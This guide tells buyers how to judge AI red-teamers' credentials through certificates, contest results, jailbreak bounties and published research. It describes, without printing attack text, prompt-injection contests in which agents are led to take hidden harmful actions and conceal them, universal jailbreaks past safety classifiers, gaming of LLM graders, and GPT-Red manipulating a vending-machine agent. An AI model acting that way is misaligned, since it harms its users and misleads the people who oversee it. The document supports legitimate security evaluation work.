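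Some of the mathematics is also new. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. Belt explains that an attacker can instead leave the weights alone and adjust the input to increase the error. With a picture, the attacker calculates which small changes to the pixels will most increase the error, makes them, and repeats until the model mistakes one object for another. People may not notice the changes. Belt found this the hardest part of the Hack The Box course and needed outside explanations as well as pen and paper. Someone testing an image classifier or a fraud detector may need this skill, but someone who attacks a chatbot only through its chat window usually doesn't.

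Buyers comparing these certificates can easily overlook how much each one covers jailbreaking. OffSec's published syllabus for AI-300 has no module devoted to it, although the company teaches it in a separate, shorter course. An OSAI holder may therefore be very good at reaching a company's files through its AI assistant but have little practice at getting a model with safeguards to discuss explosives. SANS's SEC536, the three-day course for the GAIPT exam, covers jailbreaking at length, including ways past the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. SANS also suggests taking two general courses on hacking and penetration testing before SEC536, which fits the view that AI testing builds on older skills.

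### No test of biology or chemistry

None of these exams tests judgment in biology, chemistry, radiology or nuclear science, and their published syllabuses, exam objectives and topic lists don't include those subjects. A person could hold all six certificates and be unable to tell a dangerous laboratory protocol from a useless one. OffSec forbids holders to imply that a certificate covers areas outside its scope, so a seller who offers OSAI as evidence of expertise in testing AI for biological weapons risks is misusing it.

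The answer is less simple for cyber attack, because breaking into computers is the field itself. If a model produces an attack on a known flaw, an OSCP holder can run it on a test machine to see whether it works. It is harder to judge how much uplift the model would give a real attacker, partly because its help may be unreliable. The GOAA is relevant to this question because candidates use AI to find vulnerabilities and create malicious software, and a tester measuring cyber uplift has to do similar work. But the exam has 56 questions and lasts two hours, which leaves little room for difficult cases, such as a flaw that nobody has exploited before.

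### AI help and cheating

OffSec bans AI chatbots from the OSCP+ exam, and in its policy on AI it compared using one to getting help from another person. In March 2026 the company said the OSAI exam was closed to chatbots too. It has since reversed that rule and now strongly encourages candidates to use AI throughout the exam, warning that those who don't will probably find it extremely challenging.

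A pass therefore shows what a person can do with the help of an AI tool. The person will probably work that way on the job, so the change makes the exam more realistic. But if a buyer forbids testers to send confidential material to an outside model, they may perform worse than the certificate suggests. Before the contract starts, the buyer should settle which AI tools the tester may use.

The certificate could also become weaker evidence as models get better at hacking, because more unskilled people may pass with their help. Unless OffSec makes the targets harder, a buyer should probably give a pass from 2028 less weight than one from 2026. AI help creates the same problem for contest results.

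Other issuers have different rules. GIAC allows reference material but forbids candidates to enter exam questions into AI sites such as ChatGPT. TCM Security, a smaller training company, permits AI if candidates disclose how they used it and show their own understanding, according to its *AI Tools and Certification Exams*. Examiners can assess what candidates disclose, but they rely on candidates to be honest.

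The written penalties for cheating are severe. OffSec can revoke every certificate a person holds and ban them for life for offences such as having someone else sit the exam. GIAC can revoke certificates and take legal action. It also requires candidates to avoid "exam dumps", websites that collect real or likely exam questions. Leaked questions could let someone pass a multiple-choice exam just by remembering the answers. Leaked walkthroughs could help in a practical exam too, which is presumably why OffSec keeps them confidential. These rules do not show how common cheating is, but a buyer worried about it can watch the tester work for an hour.

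### Whether a certificate predicts good work

On their AI exam pages, OffSec, Hack The Box, EC-Council and GIAC cite no study showing that certificate holders find more flaws at work than other testers. OSAI and COAE are too new for anyone to have followed their holders for long. GIAC employs measurement specialists to review its exams and set the GOAA's pass mark of 67%. This helps make the exam fair to candidates, but it may still predict job performance poorly.

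The nearest substitute is research on how employers choose staff in general. OSAI resembles what psychologists call a work-sample test, in which applicants do part of the job. COASP is closer to a job-knowledge test, in which they answer questions about it. Researchers express how well a test predicts performance as a correlation, where 0 means the test is no help and 1 means it ranks people perfectly.

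These correlations are hard to estimate because employers see the performance only of the people they hired. If a firm hires only high scorers, their scores will all be similar, and the test will look less useful than it would among all applicants. For decades researchers adjusted the correlations upwards to allow for this. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that many of these adjustments had been too large. They still found the tests useful, but considerably less so than psychologists had believed.

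Master HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates* lists the revised figures beside the standard ones from 1998. The last column here converts each revised correlation into the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly picked applicants is also the better worker, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. The conversion assumes that both scores and performance follow a bell curve.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Spread (standard deviation) | Chance of picking the better worker |
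|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 64% |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 63% |
| Work-sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 61% |

The correlation for work samples fell the most in the revision and is now slightly below that for job-knowledge tests, so a practical exam can't be assumed to predict better than a written one. But the difference is small compared with how much each correlation varies from one setting to another. The range within one standard deviation of the average is 0.24 to 0.42 for work samples and 0.27 to 0.53 for knowledge tests. Sackett's team also stressed this variation in a follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, and urged readers to look beyond the averages.

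Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, objects that the revision depends on too many subjective decisions. The dispute is mainly about intelligence tests, whose estimate fell from 0.51 to 0.31, but an objection to the method would also affect the other figures.

This research is only loosely comparable to AI red teaming. It covers many occupations and uses applicants' scores, while a certificate records only that someone passed, possibly after several attempts. Candidates also choose when to sit the exam and may prepare for months. Master HR's *Towards a Fuller Understanding of the Validity of Selection tools* points out that people can improve their results on work samples and knowledge tests through study and practice. This isn't entirely a fault in a certificate, since candidates may have learned the job by studying for it.

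The averages therefore don't show whether OSAI is a better signal than COASP. Exam design is a better reason to prefer OSAI when hiring an attacker, because a candidate who can't attack an AI system will find its exam much harder to pass than COASP's. Buyers who rely on either certificate will still misjudge many candidates.

Structured interviews did best of the three and cost very little. The interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and marks the answers against a scale written in advance. A buyer could show each proposed tester the same record of a failed attack on an agent and ask what they would try next. Someone who knows the work has to write the scale, or the buyer will reward confidence rather than skill.

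### How two employers weigh certificates

Scale AI, a labelling company, advertised in 2025 for a lead expert to oversee its cyber security tests of language models. It required at least eight years of hands-on security work, plus proven experience in at least one relevant area such as red teaming language models. It listed certificates only under preferred qualifications, naming OSCP and four other general security certificates "or equivalent". The advertisement predates OSAI and COAE, so buyers cannot judge either certificate by its absence from the list.

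OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist* advertisement, for a cyber tester on a salary of $198,000 to $320,000, mentions no certificate. The company wants substantial depth in either cyber security or the evaluation of AI models, a working knowledge of the other, and the ability to write code. It says a good security candidate can assess whether something a model has done is reliable, feasible and "meaningfully dangerous", which is close to a definition of domain judgment.

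Two advertisements can't represent a whole industry, and both are for senior staff, who have had years to build a record. Junior testers have shorter records, so a practical certificate may reasonably count for more when a firm hires one. Scale AI's advertisement also describes a method that buyers can copy to check senior testers. The person hired would assess subcontractors' proposed experts by interviewing them and reviewing their technical work.

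## The Gray Swan prompt injection contest and other competition records

When a candidate's paid work is confidential, a buyer can look at contest results instead. But a high rank can come from skill, free time or a capable AI assistant, and leaderboards rarely show which.

### How the contest worked

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which people try to break AI models. In late 2025 it held a three-week contest on prompt injection with a $40,000 prize pool. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 of which succeeded.

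The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives similar totals in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. CAISI helped with the analysis, so its account isn't fully independent, but a buyer can be fairly confident that the contest was as large as claimed.

Gray Swan designed the contest's 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. In each one, an agent was doing an ordinary job, such as sorting email or fixing code, and the contestant could insert text at one fixed place. The scenario also specified a harmful action that the contestant had to make the agent take, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read so that the user would miss it. In most scenarios, the agent also had to hide this action when it answered the user.

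A program, an LLM judge or both decided whether an attack had worked. The program checked whether the agent had taken the specified action, and the LLM judge scored the agent's answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both, seven used only the program and two used only the LLM judge. The program's verdicts are easier to trust. Gray Swan chose the LLM judge's pass mark based on experience in earlier contests and did not tune it on data from this one.

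Each attack also had to work only once. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on the same models, some failed. A buyer impressed by a particular attack should ask how often it works.

Gray Swan hid the models' names and gave each contestant a different set of aliases. This made it hard to look up a model's known weaknesses or share tips about which alias was easiest to beat, although contestants could find the easiest one by trying them.

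A strong result in the contest is evidence only of attack skill, which is part of what a client pays for. Contestants could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action to cause, whereas a real attacker usually has to discover what an agent can do and decide which actions are worth causing. The organisers also defined harm in advance, so contestants needed no domain judgment.

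### The average contestant and the top 50

About 50 people did most of the attacking. According to Dziemian and colleagues, the top 50 accounted for roughly 88% of the attempts, of the attacks submitted for judging and of the successes. The averages here follow from that figure:

| Group | Attempts per person | Successes per person |
|---|---|---|
| All 464 contestants | 585 | 19 |
| Top 50 | About 4,800 | About 150 |
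| Other 414 | About 80 | 2 or 3 |

The overall average of 19 successes is far below what the people a buyer might want to hire achieved, and far above what nearly everyone else did. Taking part in the Gray Swan contest is very weak evidence of expertise, since the 464 participants include people who tried a few attacks and left.

The totals alone, including the 88% figure, don't show whether the top 50 were more skilled or only more persistent. If the same people led in both attempts and successes, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else but tried about 60 times as often. They may still have been more skilled, because someone who has already beaten the weak models has only the strong ones left, which lowers their success rate. Dziemian and colleagues do say that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

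### What a rank can hide

In an invented example, a contestant called Heron has 60 successes from 6,000 attempts, and another called Teapot has 12 from 200. A leaderboard that counts successes puts Heron far ahead, but Teapot's success rate is six times as high, at 6% against 1%. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Spare time explains some of Heron's lead. If an attempt takes a minute, Heron spent 100 hours on the contest and Teapot a little over three. Teapot could be a working professional with one free evening, and a buyer paying by the day might reasonably prefer Teapot.

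That preference depends on what they attacked. The models in the real contest varied greatly in difficulty, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, where 0.5% of attempts succeeded, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 8.5% did. Suppose that Heron attacked only Opus and Teapot only Gemini:

| | Heron | Teapot |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 6,000 | 200 |
| Successes | 60 | 12 |
| Success rate | 1% | 6% |
| Contest average against that model | 0.5% | 8.5% |
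| Successes expected at the average rate | 30 | 17 |

Now Heron has done twice as well as the average attempt, and Teapot somewhat worse. The buyer can't tell which is the better attacker without a breakdown by model.

Attacks that beat a difficult model are also more likely to work on other models. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had beaten one model and tried them on the others. Those that had beaten Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A few successes against the strongest model in a contest are probably better evidence of skill than dozens against the weakest.

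Breadth across models and scenarios matters too, but a long list of successes may contain only one idea. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks in their sample of 2,679 successful ones. One person had written all 63, which together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Finding an attack that works so widely is impressive, arguably more so than finding 63 narrow ones, but it doesn't show what that person would do if a developer blocked it. A buyer can ask for three successes that differ as much as possible.

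The success rate depends on whether it includes practice attempts. Contestants could try an attack, read the agent's response and revise the attack before submitting anything for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts. Only 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of submissions, so a candidate could honestly quote a figure four times as high by leaving out the practice runs. Someone who practised on another copy of the model at home would have an even higher success rate.

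A low success rate may also result from sensible experiments. If Heron's first 5,000 attempts produced five successes and the last 1,000 produced 55, Heron learned a great deal from the feedback. A buyer can use the dates of the attempts to distinguish this pattern from 6,000 guesses that succeeded at a steady 1%. Fast learning is worth paying for if the job allows plenty of attempts, but it is much less useful if the client's system locks an account after ten.

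### Ties, speed and prize money

Some contests limit how much people gain from making many attacks. In an earlier Gray Swan contest, held in March and April 2025, people tried to make 22 models misbehave in 44 specified ways. The rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* counted each combination of model and misbehaviour only once per person, so repeating a success earned no further points on the main leaderboard.

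This scoring rewards breadth, but it can fail to separate the best competitors. In the results Gray Swan (2025) published, the top five people all scored 924 out of a possible 968. They had probably broken nearly everything they could, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed alone.

Speed is a poor way to compare testers who live in different time zones or have jobs. In a study of another contest, the median team solved its first task 13.6 hours after the event began but only about 19 minutes after first opening a task, so most of the delay came before teams started working.

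Ranking contestants by prize money can produce yet another order. In the 2025 Gray Swan contest, the fourth-place contestant won about $9,260, more than anyone else in the top ten, while the first-place contestant won about $7,330. The contest gave separate prizes for the total number of successes and for being the first to break a model in every way set that week. A candidate can reasonably claim to be a "top earner" or a "winner", but a buyer should know which claim the candidate is making.

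### Tasks that only some players solve

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025), the study that timed those teams, covers a ten-day contest that HackerOne and Hack The Box held in September 2025. HackerOne is a platform through which companies pay outsiders who report security flaws. In the contest's 11 tasks, players tried to get AI systems to reveal protected information or make wrong decisions. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one task, and the study calls these the active players.

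About 98% of active players solved the introductory task, and 34% solved the last one. The 98% figure is slightly misleading because people who solved nothing don't count as active. Among everyone who registered, 42% solved the introductory task.

The results also show how much each task says about a player. From the published counts, 123 of the active players solved all ten tasks before the last one, and 94 did not. If completing those ten stands in for being a strong player, the tasks compare as follows:

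| Task | Strong players who solved it | Others who solved it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 100% | 96% | About 1 |
| Last | 59% | 2% | About 28 |

Solving the introductory task is therefore almost no evidence that someone is a strong player, while solving the last task multiplies the odds by about 28, compared with 4 for the invented certificate. The introductory task was bound to be weak evidence in this comparison because the definition of a strong player requires having solved it, but the definition does not mention the last task.

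Failure at the last task is harder to interpret. About half of the players with fewer than ten solves never opened it, perhaps because they had run out of time or interest. The ratio of 28 also concerns skill at this contest's tasks, and that skill may not carry over fully to paid work.

The organisers rated ten of the tasks easy and the last one medium, and 72 players achieved a perfect score. A candidate who reports "11 out of 11" deserves credit, but the buyer should also ask how many others did the same.

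Bozdemir and colleagues refer to the same 217 entrants as both players and teams, so a buyer can't assume that one person earned a given result alone. Some contests include task difficulty in the ranking. Microsoft, for example, awarded more points for harder levels in LLMail-Inject, its contest on prompt injection through email. A rank in such a contest is easier to interpret, but the buyer still needs to know how strong the other entrants were.

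### Contest experience and skill with AI

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) gives buyers some reason not to count how many contests a candidate has entered. The researchers studied a 24-hour security contest at a university, where players solved puzzles in areas such as cryptography and web security. Players could use an AI assistant that the researchers supplied, but the contest did not involve attacking AI models. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study, and most of them were undergraduates.

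Eight of the ten highest scorers had attended two or fewer earlier contests, and four of those eight had attended none. This is less surprising given that only five of the 41 people in the study had attended five or more. A buyer who required a long contest history would have rejected most of the best players, though the result doesn't show that experience is useless. Seven of the eight said they had at least intermediate knowledge of the subjects involved, which they could have learned elsewhere.

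People who reported little contest skill but high AI skill also did fairly well. About 64% of them had intermediate or high scores, and 91% solved more than one puzzle. Of those who reported neither kind of skill, 85% solved one puzzle or none. Three people reported contest skill but little AI skill, and two of them solved one puzzle or none.

These groups are very small. The figures of 64% and 91% fit seven and ten people out of 11. Participants also rated their own expertise, which people often judge poorly. The study measured AI skill by the number of security challenges participants said they had solved with AI, so a person with "high AI skill" had also practised security. The study therefore can't show that a good prompter with no interest in security would do as well.

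It gives better evidence about how people behave when an AI assistant is available. Before the contest, 80% expected to work by trial and error. In the recorded chats, the most common approach was to paste in the whole puzzle and ask the assistant to solve it. Players usually ran the commands it suggested within seconds and rejected fewer than 1% of them. Weaker players sometimes pasted in the same puzzle repeatedly, hoping for a better answer, but this rarely worked.

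The best players gave the assistant information it lacked, such as their own theories about the puzzle and the relevant error messages. In an interview, a buyer can ask a candidate to describe a time when an AI tool was wrong and how they noticed. Someone who mostly passed commands along will probably struggle to answer in detail.

Results from team events also need some caution. One person in the study earned 60% of a three-person team's points, but the two teammates, who earned the other 40% between them, could list the same high team result on their CVs. Tang and colleagues checked who had contributed what, but warn that some individual scores may still include other people's work.

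### AI agents on the leaderboard

Tang and colleagues also gave the puzzles to AI agents working without human help. The best agent scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It took about four hours and cost just under $100 in model fees. When its developers later gave it occasional hints on the five puzzles it had failed, it solved two more, which would have put it in first place.

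That agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. A second-place finish in 2026 may therefore show only that someone on the team could run an agent, while one in 2019 is good evidence that someone could solve the puzzles.

The problem extends beyond student contests. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes a December 2025 study with Stanford in which purpose-built agents outperformed most of the human professionals at real penetration testing. Bounty leaderboards have the same problem, because an account's total payments don't show how much of the work an agent did.

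Gray Swan's 2025 contest banned automation tools and required people to write their attacks by hand. This rule is hard to enforce against someone who drafts an attack with a chatbot and types it in.

CSAW, a student-run security event, allows AI but requires evidence of how people used it. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes contests in which teams declare whether a person directed the AI, an agent worked alone, or the two shared the work. Teams then submit their chat logs or the agent's record of its actions. They get no points for a correct answer without recorded steps leading to it.

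In the main 2025 event, teams in which a person directed the AI solved an average of 2.7 of the 16 challenges. Teams of agents working alone averaged 5.5, and teams in which a person and the AI shared the work averaged 7.7. The last two averages come from only two and three teams, respectively, and those teams may simply have been more experienced. The contest's rules are more useful to a buyer than the averages, because a candidate who competed under them should have a log showing what they did themselves.

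### GPT-Red and the value of an old record

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. During training, OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and a group of other models for resisting them, so both sides kept improving. OpenAI uses GPT-Red internally and has not released it.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on its own copy of the scenarios from Gray Swan's late-2025 contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that GPT-5.5, an ordinary OpenAI model, roughly matched the human attackers with a single attempt and no chance to test its attack first.

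This is bad news for testers whose skill is close to the contest average, since a client could get similar results from a model it may already use. It is much weaker evidence about the best testers, because Wallace and colleagues compare the models with human attackers on average, and the top 50's results show that the average is a poor guide to the strongest contestants. The contestants also had less time with GPT-5.1 than with most of the other models, because Gray Swan added it only for the last part of the contest.

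Wallace and colleagues also say that their result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people overall, since people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. The contest could not test this ability because it supplied the scenarios and goals. The ability to find new ones is now one of the main reasons for a buyer to hire a person. A useful interview task is to describe a new AI product and ask the candidate what they would attack and why, before they write any prompts.

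GPT-Red can also work outside a prepared exercise. Given a description of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and a simulation to practise on, it got the real machine's agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. But OpenAI chose these goals, so someone still had to decide what was worth attacking.

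The same research shows how quickly a contest record goes out of date. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 to resist prompt injection. When Wallace and colleagues tried the contestants' attacks on GPT-5.6, none worked. The judge recorded one success, but a person checked it and found that the judge was wrong.

Someone who did well in late 2025 by reusing a few favourite attacks might find no vulnerabilities in a system built on GPT-5.6, while skill at studying how each model responds should last longer. Gray Swan intends to run new contests every quarter with new scenarios and current models. Good results in three of them, against three generations of models, would be far more convincing than one excellent result from 2025.

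### Linking a pseudonym to a person

Many contestants compete under pseudonyms, so a buyer has to confirm that the account belongs to the candidate. Sometimes the organiser has already published the connection. Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming*, an article on Gray Swan's website, identifies "Clovis Mint", one of the five people who tied on 924, as a red-team engineer at the company. It also says that Gray Swan has hired or contracted more than 14 contest winners. This suggests the organiser considers its own results a useful signal, although it could also see far more detail than a leaderboard shows.

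Microsoft used real names for LLMail-Inject. Its *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) lists the five members of the second-highest-scoring team, which came from the security company Trend Micro and solved 36 levels. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) lists the same people as co-authors and gives their employer. A buyer can check the name in the contract against both lists in a few minutes. Neither list shows how the five divided the work.

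If no such record exists, the buyer can choose a random phrase and ask the candidate to add it to the account's public profile. This proves that the candidate controls the account today, but not that they were the only person who used it. The buyer can get stronger evidence by asking the organiser, with the candidate's written permission, to confirm the name on the registration or prize payment. Organisers may refuse for privacy reasons, and a refusal shouldn't count against the candidate.

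Once the identity is settled, the buyer can ask for the details that the leaderboard leaves out:

- the number of attempts, submissions and successes, broken down by model and task
- the dates of the contest and of the candidate's successes
- the number of people who entered, and how many matched or beat the result
- whether the candidate competed alone, and if not, which part was theirs
- the contest's rules on AI and automation, and the tools the candidate used

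The candidate may not have all of this, but the organiser often does, since it has to record attempts to judge them. A buyer doesn't need the text of the attacks, which the rules may forbid the candidate to share. Gray Swan's 2025 rules, for instance, kept successful attacks private until 30 days after the contest ended.

If the contest's rules on AI tools were loose or the candidate's answers about using them are vague, a short trial can help. The buyer gives the candidate two similar test agents and the same number of attempts on each, but allows AI tools on only one. A large difference in results matters mainly if the contract restricts AI tools.

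## Anthropic's bounty for breaking its safeguards, and published attack research

Unlike a contest rank, which compares someone with the other entrants, a bounty payment shows that a company examined a finding and decided to pay for it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran a bounty through HackerOne in 2024. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes whom the company recruited and what it paid for.

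Participants attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had guarded with classifiers. These are separate AI models that screen prompts and answers for help with CBRN weapons. Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and asked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. It offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got the model to answer.

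### Whom Anthropic recruited

About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. The stated criteria were available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgment. Applicants answered open-ended questions, and an older Claude model scored their answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited the highest scorers, plus six people it found in other ways. Sorting 800 applications this way takes little effort, but it rewards people who write well about jailbreaking.

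Applicants also chose one of three descriptions of their experience: new and looking to get started, part-time or hobbyist, or full-time bug-bounty hunter. Most of those invited had jailbroken models before. The group included university professors and paid red-teaming contractors as well as beginners.

The paper's results and its appendix on recruitment don't break down success by experience, so a buyer can't learn from this bounty whether the full-time hunters did better than the beginners. A breakdown would have been hard to interpret anyway, because people chose their own experience labels and Anthropic had already turned away the low scorers, a difficulty that studies of hiring tests share.

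Many of those invited did very little. Sharma and colleagues count participants as active once they had sent 15 prompts and the classifiers had blocked them three times, which might take half an hour. Only 183 people met that threshold. Someone who truthfully claims to have been "selected for Anthropic's private red-teaming programme" could be one of the 222 who did not.

### What the money paid for

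Anthropic estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours on the bounty, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. It based the estimate on usage logs, calibrated with hours reported by 69 participants, which may be too high. It paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys at $50 each. The bounties alone paid roughly $20 an hour, or between $12 and $28 using the ends of that interval. An experienced consultant could easily have decided that the work wasn't worth the time, so the absence of a bounty payment on a CV is very weak evidence against anyone.

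Participants submitted 113 reports, of which 85 were valid and on the right subject. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports contained more than six answers that met this standard. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to that of the model without safeguards, the best single report contained five answers, and the best participant got six across several reports.

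Another report appeared to succeed completely, but it relied on a mistake in how Anthropic had deployed the classifiers. The paper reasonably excludes it from a study of classifiers, but it still matters to someone hiring a tester, because the participant found a real flaw in the system.

The payments are also less informative than they look. An LLM judge compared each answer with a marking scheme, and participants could earn money with a score of half the unguarded model's average. When Anthropic's researchers read some of the high-scoring answers, they found that many matched the marking scheme but lacked the detail needed to do anything dangerous. They concluded that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the grading. That takes ingenuity, but it doesn't show a client whether a model would help build a weapon.

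### What later bounties found

The robustness result is out of date. It came from a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product, and attackers have since broken several of its successors.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened an improved version to public testing, with eight levels, each a question on chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and the four shared $55,000.

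*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on four systems that Anthropic tested afterwards, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. It classes an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that got all eight answers |
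|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheap first check, stronger second one | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | None |

Bounty participants made more than half a million attempts on the third system without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert red teamers working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Their result, which is given in a footnote, is the most important one for anyone choosing testers.

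Bounties for newer models also cover cyber attacks. SC Media reports that a bounty for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked only on specific tasks, and no universal one. Given what happened with the third system, a buyer should ask who made those attempts before finding the number very reassuring.

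### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has been more selective about who may attack its biological safeguards. When OpenAI (2025) opened a biology bounty in July 2025, it invited people from a "vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and considered new applicants, who gave their name, affiliation and a brief track record. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear ten questions.

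OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept that reward but cut the number of questions to five. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. The application is still short, covering name, affiliation and experience, and the announcement sets no minimum qualification.

Applicants don't need to be biologists. OpenAI wanted applicants to its GPT-5.5 bounty to have experience in AI red teaming, security or biosafety, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. This makes sense because OpenAI supplies the questions, so participants only need to be skilled at attacking the model.

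OpenAI has advertised for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* to review applications to the bounty and any submissions that need biological expertise. Before OpenAI makes an award, the specialist will also lead a final review of the biological risk, covering severity, impact, novelty and mitigation. The advertisement suggests at least eight years of technical CBRN experience and offers a salary of up to $320,000.

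OpenAI thus treats finding a break and judging its danger as separate jobs. It requires attackers to fill in a short form and reviewers to have spent most of a career in the field. Two such reviewers can still disagree about the same answer, but either is likely to notice when an impressive-looking protocol would fail.

A bounty winner who applies for other work may therefore have strong evidence of attack skill but no evidence of domain judgment. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. The scale has separate scores for how much a jailbreak would help people who already know the field and how much skill with language models someone needs to use it. A finding can score high on one and low on the other.

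### Confirming a paid finding

Anyone could tick "Full-time bug-bounty hunter" on Anthropic's form. To be paid for an attack, however, a participant had to make it work on a system they didn't control and convince a company that had reason to doubt it. Anthropic required the identification numbers of the messages involved. If a report passed on two or more questions, the company used these numbers to retrieve the original exchange from its own records and grade it again. A candidate would have had much more trouble inventing one of those exchanges than exaggerating their experience in an interview.

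The buyer still has to find out what the payment was for. A person could truthfully say "Anthropic paid me for red teaming" after receiving $50 for answering a survey. Anthropic also paid for partial successes, and in the February 2025 trial it added prizes for two entrants who had not won the advertised ones.

There are three ways to check:

- **Platform profile.** This is the quickest, but private programmes may not appear on it.
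- **Public credit.** The developer names the person and describes the result on its own website.
- **Letter from the developer.** The buyer should request it through the company's published contact details, because a candidate could supply a friend's address.

A useful letter includes the names of the programme and the model, the dates, whether the finding was complete or partial, whether the person worked alone, and who judged the result. It can leave out the details of the attack.

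The February 2025 trial is a good example of public credit because a buyer can connect a real name, an account and a specific result in five minutes. Anthropic's page names Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova as the team that used the universal jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* quotes Asanova and gives the handle @saltyn.

The record doesn't show how the two divided the work, and it concerns a model from 2024. An automated grader also told entrants whether each answer was detailed enough, so they could succeed without knowing any chemistry. These limits don't make the attack less impressive.

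### Papers, advisories and credited disclosures

Published research has an advantage over a bounty payment because strangers can examine the work. A paper should explain what the author attacked, how often the attack worked and how they judged success. A security advisory is a notice, usually from the software's maker, that describes a flaw and the versions affected, and often thanks the person who reported it. A credited disclosure can be as short as a line of thanks on a company's website, which proves little more than that the company accepted the report.

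For any of these, a buyer should check five things:

1. Which part did this person do?
2. Has anyone outside the author's team reproduced the result?
3. When did the work take place?
4. Which systems did the author attack, and with what safeguards switched on?
5. Will the author work on this job?

Author lists are especially unreliable on the first point. The Constitutional Classifiers++ paper has 29 authors, and its statement of contributions credits two of them, Logan Howard and Giulio Zhou, with conducting the red teaming. Most of the others built classifiers, ran infrastructure or managed people. The bounty participants, who made most of the attempts, are thanked only as a group, so a buyer who relied on the author list would miss nearly everyone who did the attacking.

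A report by Franco (2026) is easier to assess. Nicola Franco heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin, and a buyer can confirm that with the institute. The June 2026 report covers two named models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. It describes an automated campaign with 7,826 different harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. Three AI models rechecked every apparent success, and Franco counted only those that a majority confirmed.

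The second round of judging is a good sign, since a single AI judge often counts too many successes. But the same project ran both stages, so the second round isn't reproduction by outsiders. Because the judges were AI models, the report also doesn't show that its author can recognise a dangerous answer about a pathogen. Franco would be a credible candidate to design a large automated test, and the buyer would want to ask who else worked on the campaign and who built its software.

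Severity claims need particular care. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the industry has no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, so a candidate who lists a "critical" jailbreak on a CV may have chosen that rating themselves.

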